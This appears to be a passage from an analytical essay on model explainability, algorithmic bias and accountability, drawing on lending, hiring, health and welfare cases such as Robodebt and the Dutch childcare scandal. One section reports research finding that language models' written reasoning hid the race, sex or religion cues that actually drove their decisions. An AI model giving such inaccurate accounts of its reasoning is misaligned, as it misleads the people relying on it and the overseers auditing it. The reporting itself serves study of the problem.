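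Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from one of the original datasets and tested it on the other 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than the opaque models they compared it with, and its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. They suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. The strange shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered all normal rates as zero.

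This is the best case for explanation, because ordinary testing would have missed the mistake. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, so the model's predictions for them would have matched the actual deaths. But the graph alone doesn't show that anything is wrong either. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair only if a hospital wants to use it to choose their treatment.

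The asthma rule was also easier to catch because it was so surprising. An equally wrong pattern that sounded sensible might never have come up at a project meeting.

### X-ray models that learned the wrong cues

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays with great accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that such models relied on features unrelated to the disease. Images of infected and uninfected people often came from different sources, so a model could do well by recognising the source, for example from the text markers that hospitals put on their images.

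Explanation tools identified these shortcuts only after testing had revealed a problem. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the researchers built hundreds of models like those in the published studies, found that they performed worse on new datasets, and then set out to find the cause.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model on data from other hospitals is not enough, because a shortcut can work in more than one hospital. If two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients lying in bed, a model that recognises the position will do well in both without learning much about lungs. The models probably did little harm in practice. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests.

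Heat maps can also leave it unclear whether a model relies on irrelevant features. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined heat maps for cases that a model had correctly identified as COVID-19. The maps consistently highlighted relevant areas such as the lower lungs, but some also highlighted heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the image. To find out whether the model needed the wires, an evaluator would have to erase them from the image and run the model again.

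DeGrave and colleagues were looking for a flaw and had full access to the models. In the experiment described in the previous section, the clinicians had neither advantage, and accurate heat maps of a deliberately biased model didn't significantly help them.

### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing accurately

American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. In the health system it examined, patients with risk scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme.

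The algorithm did not use race as an input, but black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Choosing equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the proportion of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

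The cause was the label, the outcome that developers train a model to predict. The developers had used future medical costs as a stand-in for future health needs. Black patients received less care than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so their care cost $1,801 a year less. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill they were.

A feature attribution would probably not have revealed this. It would have shown that the score depended on earlier costs, diagnoses and medicines, all sensible inputs for predicting costs. A sentence telling hospitals that the score predicted spending would have been more useful than an attribution chart, but somebody would still have had to ask whether spending was a fair measure of need.

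Comparing groups doesn't always reveal bias either. When Obermeyer and colleagues also compared patients' actual costs, the algorithm looked almost perfectly fair. They found the bias because they had health records and compared patients' health, and they could explain it because they knew what the algorithm was trained to predict, which outside auditors usually don't know.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors saw information about each patient and helped decide who joined the programme. Black people made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the programme had picked people at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

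The bias was fairly simple to reduce once people knew its cause. The manufacturer confirmed the results on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. By their measure, the new label reduced the bias by 84% without anyone having to make the model easier to understand.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple Card had offered him 20 times as much credit as his wife, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Other customers made similar complaints. Banking Dive reported that Hansson accused Apple and Goldman Sachs, the card's issuing bank, of leaving credit assessment to "a black box".

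New York's financial regulator investigated discrimination claims about the Apple Card and published its report in March 2021. It examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. It also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. According to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, the bank gave lawful reasons in every case, such as credit scores, debts and income.

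The regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which had undermined customers' trust. Better explanations at the start might have prevented some complaints. For example, a letter could have corrected a misunderstanding noted by the regulator's superintendent, that authorised users of a spouse's account may wrongly believe they have the same credit profile as the spouse.

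However, neither the statistics nor the individual reasons show whether the system is fair to women in a broader sense. If a couple has kept its accounts in the husband's name, the wife may have a thinner credit history for that reason alone. A comparison of people with similar credit characteristics treats this as a legitimate difference between the spouses. The superintendent seems to have had a similar problem in mind when calling for credit-scoring models and discrimination laws to be updated.

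### How a proxy escapes an attribution

A proxy is an input that carries information about something else. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity. Suppose a bank's simple model predicts a default risk of 0.15 for applicants in the north of a city and 0.35 for those in the south. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.25. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups.

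| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the north | 800 | 300 |
| Applicants in the south | 200 | 700 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 30% |

An analyst who suspects discrimination adds ethnicity to the list of factors and computes SHAP values for a refused applicant from group B who lives in the south. Her predicted risk is 0.35 and the average for all 2,000 applicants is 0.24, so there is a gap of 0.11 to explain. With the common shortcut, the analyst fills in unknown factors from everybody's files. Changing her ethnicity while keeping her postcode never changes the prediction, so

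$$\phi_{\text{ethnicity}}=\tfrac12(0.24-0.24)+\tfrac12(0.35-0.35)=0$$

The postcode gets the whole 0.11 and ethnicity gets zero. Ethnicity would get zero for all the other applicants too, even though the bank approves group A at well over twice the rate of group B.

The result changes if the analyst follows the strict definition and fills in an unknown postcode only from people of the same ethnicity. Members of group B have an average predicted risk of 0.29, so knowing only her ethnicity raises the expected prediction from 0.24 to 0.29:

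$$\phi_{\text{ethnicity}}=\tfrac12(0.29-0.24)+\tfrac12(0.35-0.35)=0.025$$

The strict version therefore gives some weight to a factor the model never uses. This helps someone looking for proxies but misleads someone who wants to know what the model does. The strict version also requires the bank to know each applicant's ethnicity, and a bank with that information can simply compare approval rates across ethnic groups.

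A readable model has the same problem. Readers can see that this one penalises the south, but they need to know who lives there to understand what that means for group B. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the same information may be spread across income, shopping habits and length of residence, so that no single input looks suspicious.

The approval rates don't show whether the difference is justified either. To judge that, the bank would need to know whether people in the south default more often, and whether another factor could predict defaults with less harm to group B.

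### Tests of explanation tools on lending models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) is the most thorough test of whether explanation tools help lenders with such problems. The two economists, then both at Stanford, worked with the American research organisation FinRegLab. They tested tools from seven companies, and open-source methods such as SHAP and LIME, on credit models trained on real credit bureau records. The records did not include race, so the researchers inferred which applicants belonged to a minority.

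The researchers asked each tool to name the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between minority applicants and others. They then adjusted the data so that both groups had the same distribution of those inputs, and checked how much the gap shrank. Some tools passed even on complex models, while others did no better than picking inputs at random. The good tools used both how strongly an input was related to minority status and how much the model relied on it. On complex models, pairs of the best tools had between five and six of their ten inputs in common on average, and pairs of the worst had fewer than one.

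But removing the inputs that the tools had identified as causes of the gap did little to reduce it and often made the model much less accurate. This makes sense if other inputs carry the same information. In my postcode example, if the bank deleted the postcode, a retrained model might use the applicant's branch instead.

Software that searched automatically for fairer versions of the model did much better. Some of it trained the model both to be accurate and to keep the gap small. With one complex model and a lenient cut-off, the original versions approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others. The fairest alternatives from three such methods raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points without lowering approvals for other applicants as a group. However, the lender would also approve more people who went on to default.

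In a shorter paper on the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) conclude that the traditional link between finding the causes of a disparity and reducing it may be weaker for machine learning models. A limitation of the study favours this conclusion. The credit bureau had hidden the descriptions of many inputs, so nobody could use knowledge of lending to replace a harmful input with a better one, as lenders did when they switched from income alone to the debt-to-income ratio.

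Blattner and Spiess also tested the tools' advice to refused applicants, asking for a few changes that would get them approved within a year. For a logistic regression model, the tools proposed eight changes on average, and 80% of applicants would have been approved after making them. For a complex neural network, the average was 137, inflated by one tool that suggested more than 500, and only 27% of applicants would have been approved. Many of the changes were larger than any that real borrowers had made in a year.

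The results on unexpected behaviour were more encouraging. When the researchers applied the models to data from a different period, some tools could identify the inputs behind much of the change in the predictions. A bank could use such a tool to investigate why its model had suddenly started rejecting more applicants.

The study's complex models were also more accurate and less unequal than most of the simple ones. This is some evidence against assuming that a simpler model will be fairer, though lenders may get different results because these were not finished commercial models.

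### Whether people notice bias in an explanation

An explanation that contains evidence of bias helps only if people recognise that evidence. In an experiment published in 2024 by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues, people guessed someone's occupation from a short biography with an AI model's help. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the model.

The explanations did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. When the highlighted words were clearly about gender and irrelevant to the job, people overruled more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, people followed more of the model's recommendations, including its stereotyped mistakes. The explanations' effect on fairness therefore depended on which words they highlighted, and they could make people more likely to accept a biased model's recommendations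 if it relied on words that seemed relevant to the job.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected trait directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped participants detect the direct bias but not the indirect kind. Telling participants about the bias and the proxy's link to the trait did help them detect the indirect bias. A bank could similarly tell its officers that postcode is closely related to ethnicity in their city, but it would first have to discover that link.

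### Language models in hiring and care

The invented loan applications described earlier suggest that language models' explanations, though fluent, do not reliably reveal bias. The models rarely mentioned religion when it had changed their decision.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found something similar in hiring in 2025. They gave language models CVs that differed only in details indicating the candidate's race and sex. Once they added realistic context, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, several models favoured black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably remove the bias, but altering their internal representations of race and sex reduced the differences to below 2.5%. Looking inside the models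 therefore helped the researchers reduce the bias after they had found it by comparing outcomes.

In social care, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested language models that summarise case notes for social workers. Rickman took real notes on 617 people, created versions with the person's sex swapped, and compared the summaries. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems in stronger terms than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Given the same notes, Gemma might describe a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but a woman as independent despite her limitations. A social worker reading either summary would have no reason to object to it, and councils use such information to decide how much care people get.

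Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital or employer should repeat the tests on the model it plans to use. Swapping a detail takes little effort and doesn't require data about real people's ethnicity or religion. However, the method misses proxies, because changing "man" to "woman" leaves the rest of the person's history unchanged.

### What the law requires lenders to look for

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, or using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. Blattner and Spiess describe the traditional test for disparate impact. The complainant first shows that a practice has an unequal effect. The lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory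 alternative would meet that need. This test gave lenders a reason to search for fairer models.

That reason is weaker now that Regulation B no longer includes the effects test. Mortgages are different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and changing Regulation B does not affect that ruling. Deliberate discrimination, such as using a postcode to exclude an ethnic group, remains unlawful for all credit.

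States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. An attribution would have listed that rate as a factor, and many readers would have thought it reasonable.

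Lenders can compare groups only if they know which applicants belong to each. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex, so they often have to infer these from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

European banks face a similar difficulty because the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data were not enough. The July 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. A bank that bought its credit model could therefore test it for bias on its own customers. But the amendment doesn't oblige customers to reveal their ethnicity, and many banks have never asked. Banks can already test for bias by sex and age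 more easily, because neither is on the GDPR's list of sensitive data.

### What explanations can find that group tests miss

Group tests find only the differences that someone looks for. A regulator would think to compare men with women, but probably not pneumonia patients with and without asthma, or X-rays with and without an arrow. A person who reads a model's graphs can come across a problem that nobody had suspected.

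Group tests also need a reliable record of what should have happened. In the pneumonia data, the outcomes were misleading because they reflected the care patients had received. More data of the same kind would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Small organisations may not have enough cases to detect bias by comparing outcomes between groups. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 70% of another, it needs about 290 applicants from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A credit union with 40 minority applicants a year would need more than seven years to get that many. It could instead read its scorecard in an afternoon and check whether there is a good reason to include each item.

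Explanations can also help locate the cause of a gap that a group test has found. Suppose our bank discovers that it refuses one ethnic group unusually often, and a reliable attribution shows that existing debt accounts for most of the difference. If the bank checks the records behind the debts, it may find that many belong to other people, because the credit agency matches debts by name alone and a few surnames are very common in this group. Without that check, the bank might conclude that people in this group simply owe more. Once it finds the error, the bank should correct the matching, since a fairer model trained on the same files would still use other people's debts.

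## Whether disclosure leads to anyone answering for harm

A bank that discovers it has been counting other people's debts against applicants can correct its data without telling those it wrongly refused. They could get redress only if someone outside the bank found out and made it respond, acting as what Bovens calls a forum. Transparency rules usually help outsiders find out and assume that they will then make the bank respond. Governments and insurers have already harmed large numbers of people with the help of automated systems, and those cases can show what made them answer for it.

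### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013, a model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Neither the officials doing the checks nor the parents were told why an application had scored high.

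An official who found a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could demand back the whole year's allowance, often thousands of euros. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many lost their savings or homes.

The model caused only part of the harm. The tax authority suspected many families because it was investigating the agency that had arranged their childminder. The all-or-nothing repayments came from a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Parents could appeal, but for years judges agreed with the tax authority.

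Outsiders gradually uncovered the scandal. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency, noticed that many of its customers had lost their allowance at the same time. The National Ombudsman investigated 232 of these families and recommended compensation in 2017, but the authority didn't pay it. From 2018, two journalists and a few persistent members of parliament obtained internal documents. When parents asked for their own files in 2019, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

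The junior finance minister resigned that December. A parliamentary inquiry reported a year later, and in January 2021 the whole government resigned. The state promised each affected parent at least €30,000. The data protection authority, which could demand the tax authority's records, found that the tax authority had used nationality in a discriminatory way. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, and Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after the next election.

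A chart of the model's main factors might have led an official to object to the use of nationality, but it would not have changed the repayment rule. People inside the authority also understood the problem by 2017, when one of its legal advisers wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020.

### Robodebt, a rule that anyone could explain

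Australia's welfare debt scheme, mentioned earlier, is a better test of explanation because its method, spreading a year's income evenly over the year, was so simple. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income while claiming. The system would divide A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in a year, treat the resulting A$1,000 as their income for each fortnight on benefits, and send them a debt notice unless they could prove otherwise.

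Journalists and campaigners had explained this publicly by early 2017, yet the scheme ran until November 2019. By then the government had claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

Several bodies could have stopped the scheme sooner. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled from March 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other claimants could not cite them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not say whether the scheme was lawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

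The scheme ended after Victoria Legal Aid took it to the Federal Court. In the first case, the government reduced the claimant's debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. The government also dropped the debt of the second claimant, Deanna Amato, but her case continued because of a dispute over interest on the money it had taken. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis.

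The Australian government then repaid or cancelled the debts and settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the royal commission had revealed more of the officials' conduct. The commission could compel witnesses to testify and require documents to be produced. Its 2023 report led to an inquiry that found 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those who had left the public service could no longer be demoted or fined.

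### Insurers and the length of a hospital patient's recovery

In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which provide publicly funded health cover, mostly to people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of nursing or rehabilitation a patient will need after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that internal documents showed naviHealth wanted patients' stays in 2023 to be within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

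Patients could not see the predictions or the target. The news site STAT exposed both in 2023, and that November several families sued. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed against such denials won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. If so, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and an insurer would lose very little by wrongly denying care. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not the tool's error rate, although social media posts have suggested it is.

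Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers are less extreme but show a similar pattern. Potter, a critic of the industry, reports that they denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. About 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. If appeals would have overturned even 40% of those, more than a million wrongful denials were never corrected. These figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

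The families' case has survived because UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that physicians and clinical staff would make the decisions. Federal law blocked several other claims, but the families can still argue that the company broke this contract by letting software decide. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It wanted to address first whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, but the judge thought splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate work, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

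In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also name the members of its internal AI review board and produce records on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. It also has to identify the medical directors and coordinators behind the coverage denials for 300 proposed class members, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's.

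But UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, data and rules, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. This makes sense because the dispute is about who decided, and a bonus scheme or a disciplinary target may show more about that than the model's formula. Families who wanted to prove that a prediction was medically wrong would have a stronger argument for seeing the formula.

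The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding was one reason the judge let the families see documents from 2017 onwards, though it doesn't prove that the tool caused the denials.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent other patients, and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) asked to add a defence, the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates that a regulator has approved. The judge allowed this on 1 September and, in a *Scheduling Order* (2026), asked both sides to propose new deadlines,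 so both dates may slip. Humana faces a similar class action over the same tool. Cigna is defending a case about a different system, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

These scandals came out through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries. Disclosure laws are meant to make such information public routinely. Researchers have studied New York City's Local Law 144 more closely than most. It applies to hiring, which is not a regulated sector in the same sense as banking. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

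*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but an outsider can't tell which of those broke the law and which had nothing to report, the situation that gives the paper its title. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other criterion. Each employer decides whether that is true of its own hiring. Two companies could use identical software, and only one would have to publish an audit.

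Publishing an audit can also be riskier than not publishing one. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while an audit that reveals a disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. The central figure in each is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below that level, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

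Many of the published ratios were also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. To see how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assume that all the missing people belong to one group. If the tool selected $s$ of that group's $n$ known members and $x$ people are missing, then

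$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The women's true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 90 out of 150, and their impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that could be checked might really be below 0.8. Assuming instead that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants lowers the figure to 28%, which is still high for a document meant to reassure people.

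Some audits were almost meaningless. At least one used random numbers in place of real applicants' scores. Several employers replaced the first year's audit with the second at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

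The law relies on job seekers to complain, but Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a finding that they can't be expected to find or use the documents. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, so job seekers who did try to complain could easily have got nowhere. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

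The documents contained evidence of possible violations, but the department, which can fine companies, mostly missed it. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, such as handling complaints properly and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. These changes could make the law much more useful without requiring employers to publish anything new.

### Britain's register of algorithmic tools

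The British government publishes a register in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use, including each tool's purpose, data and human oversight. Central government departments have been required to use it since February 2024, under a policy, not a statute. That November, the *Guardian* reported that no department had added an entry since the requirement began. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later found that the register held only 33 records in January 2025. More have been added since, but a department that leaves out a tool faces no fine, and a person who suspects an omission can't appeal to anyone with the power to order a correction.

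In 2024 the Public Law Project, a charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain the department's internal assessment of a model used to detect fraud in applications for advance benefit payments. The assessment found that the model selected people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept using the model, replying that officials make the final decision and that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination.

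Freedom of information law gave the charity the right to choose the question and to challenge a refusal before an independent commissioner, neither of which the register provides. But it did not give anyone the power to make the department change the model. New York City's oversight of its own agencies has a similar weakness. City & State New York (2026) reports that a state audit this year drew attention to the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

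### How often notices and access rights change a decision

Supporters of individual explanations may say that this is not a fair test of their view, since a refused applicant knows the decision affected her and has a strong reason to act. There is very little evidence on how often people who receive an American adverse action notice get the decision reversed. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a large sample of refused applicants from the notice to a second decision. The same is true of people who use the GDPR to ask about an automated decision.

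The closest American evidence concerns credit reports. Applicants who are refused credit can get a free copy of their report if the lender relied on it. In a study for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 people go through their reports with expert help. Around a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score. Disputing the errors raised the scores of about 5% of all participants enough to move them into a category of borrowers offered cheaper loans. Checking can therefore help, but these people had assistance and had agreed to take part, so the study doesn't show how many people check their reports after receiving a two-line list of reasons.

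European access rights seem to achieve most when an organisation supports the people who use them. CK won her case against the Austrian credit agency only after years in court. When Uber drivers lost their accounts after automated fraud checks, a union and a data rights group supported their request for an explanation. An Amsterdam appeal court ruled in the drivers' favour in 2023, finding that the human involvement Uber described was largely symbolic, and another court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not complying. But a few well-known victories are weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary person writes to a bank alone.

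The insurance figures are the best guide to how many people would use a right of appeal, and they are discouragingly low. Only 12% of patients contest a refusal of medical care, and the share of people who would contest a refused credit card is probably not much higher.

### What became of Colorado's law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first general American law on high-stakes AI decisions. It would have required an organisation that used AI to refuse somebody a job, a loan, insurance or a public service to give its reasons, say how much the AI had contributed, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. The organisation would also have had to tell the attorney general if it discovered that its system had discriminated.

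None of this took effect. After business groups objected, legislators postponed the law to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, and on 14 May the state repealed and replaced it, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the new law as narrower.

The duties to explain and to hear appeals survived in a changed form. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that an organisation will have 30 days after an adverse decision to describe it in plain language and state the technology's role. The organisation must also let people correct their data and tell them how to get more information and request "meaningful human review".

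People cannot sue if an organisation ignores these duties. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 an offender generally gets 60 days to fix the violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The loan applicant could wait 30 days for an explanation, receive nothing, complain to the attorney general and see the bank avoid any penalty by sending the explanation two months later.

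The attorney general may pursue few cases at first. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the office as intending to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw complains that this promise is not binding and wants a grace period of at least a year, while the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The starting date is also uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because of xAI's case against the earlier law, but Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still expects the duties to apply from 1 January 2027.

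### Seeing a system and holding it to account

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford predicted many of these problems in 2016. They argued that people who call for transparency tend to assume, wrongly, that seeing a system is enough to understand it and that understanding it is enough to govern it. If nobody can act on what a disclosure reveals, the people responsible can carry on as before, and the public may become more cynical. An organisation can also bury the important facts in a mass of documents.

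They also doubted that looking inside a model was the right place to start. Like the supporters of records and audits, they wanted people to examine the organisation around it. The Dutch case supports them, because its harshest part, a repayment rule, was not in the model. Robodebt does too, because hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful demands based on a calculation that was easy to understand.

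Still, courts and journalists can't act on what they don't know. STAT needed naviHealth's internal documents, the Dutch parliament needed the tax authority's memos, and the royal commission needed the legal advice from 2014. Without them, the officials and companies would probably have admitted much less. Ananny and Crawford could accept all of this, since they deny that transparency is sufficient for accountability but do not recommend secrecy.

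The reply is right about access but gives little support to publication. Organisations had published almost none of the decisive documents in these cases, either by choice or because a transparency law required it. Somebody leaked the documents or had the power to demand them. Journalists might have learned sooner from a public register that a model existed, and saved some time, but it is hard to imagine the Dutch tax authority writing in one that it treated foreigners as more likely to be fraudsters.

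A court can sometimes stop a system without seeing how it works. In 2020 judges in The Hague stopped SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag possible benefit fraud. The state would not disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check whether it discriminated. They counted this against the state and ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. This approach is attractive because an organisation that keeps its system secret weakens its own case.

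### What was present when somebody answered

| Case | Who could demand records | What those records showed | Who has answered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament, data protection authority | Use of nationality, an ignored legal memo | A junior minister, then the government |
| Robodebt | Federal Court, royal commission | Early doubts about legality | The state, and 12 officials by name or rank |
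| UnitedHealth | Federal court | Handover ordered in 2026 | Nobody |
| Local Law 144 | City department, after a complaint | Little, because it rarely looked | No employer, as far as researchers knew in 2025 |
| British register | Nobody, under the register itself | Only what departments enter | Nobody |

In both cases where people answered for harm, a body that could compel disclosure obtained internal records and could either act on them or embarrass those who had the authority to. Neither outcome depended on anyone explaining a model's individual outputs. The sample is small, and it is biased because nobody can study a scandal that stayed hidden. A model that underpays everyone by 2%, for example, might never cause a scandal. But the pattern is consistent with what happened in New York, where the information was public and the enforcer hardly used it.

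A route of appeal also mattered, but it was not enough on its own. People could appeal in all three scandals, and in Australia and the United States many of those who did won. An institution can still give way to the few who appeal and treat everyone else as before. Australia did this for over two years by accepting the tribunal's rulings one at a time. The scheme ended only when a higher court was about to rule on a principle that would apply to all the debts. Regulators could make successful appeals help more people by requiring an organisation that loses one to look for others with the same problem. The organisation can do this only if it has kept the kind of logs described earlier.

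The condition most often missing was a named person who was responsible. The Dutch ministers resigned under political pressure, and the Australian inquiry identified officials years later, when several had already left. UnitedHealth must now name the people on its AI review board, more than six years after it started using the tool. A British bank would have had to tell its regulator in advance which senior manager was responsible.
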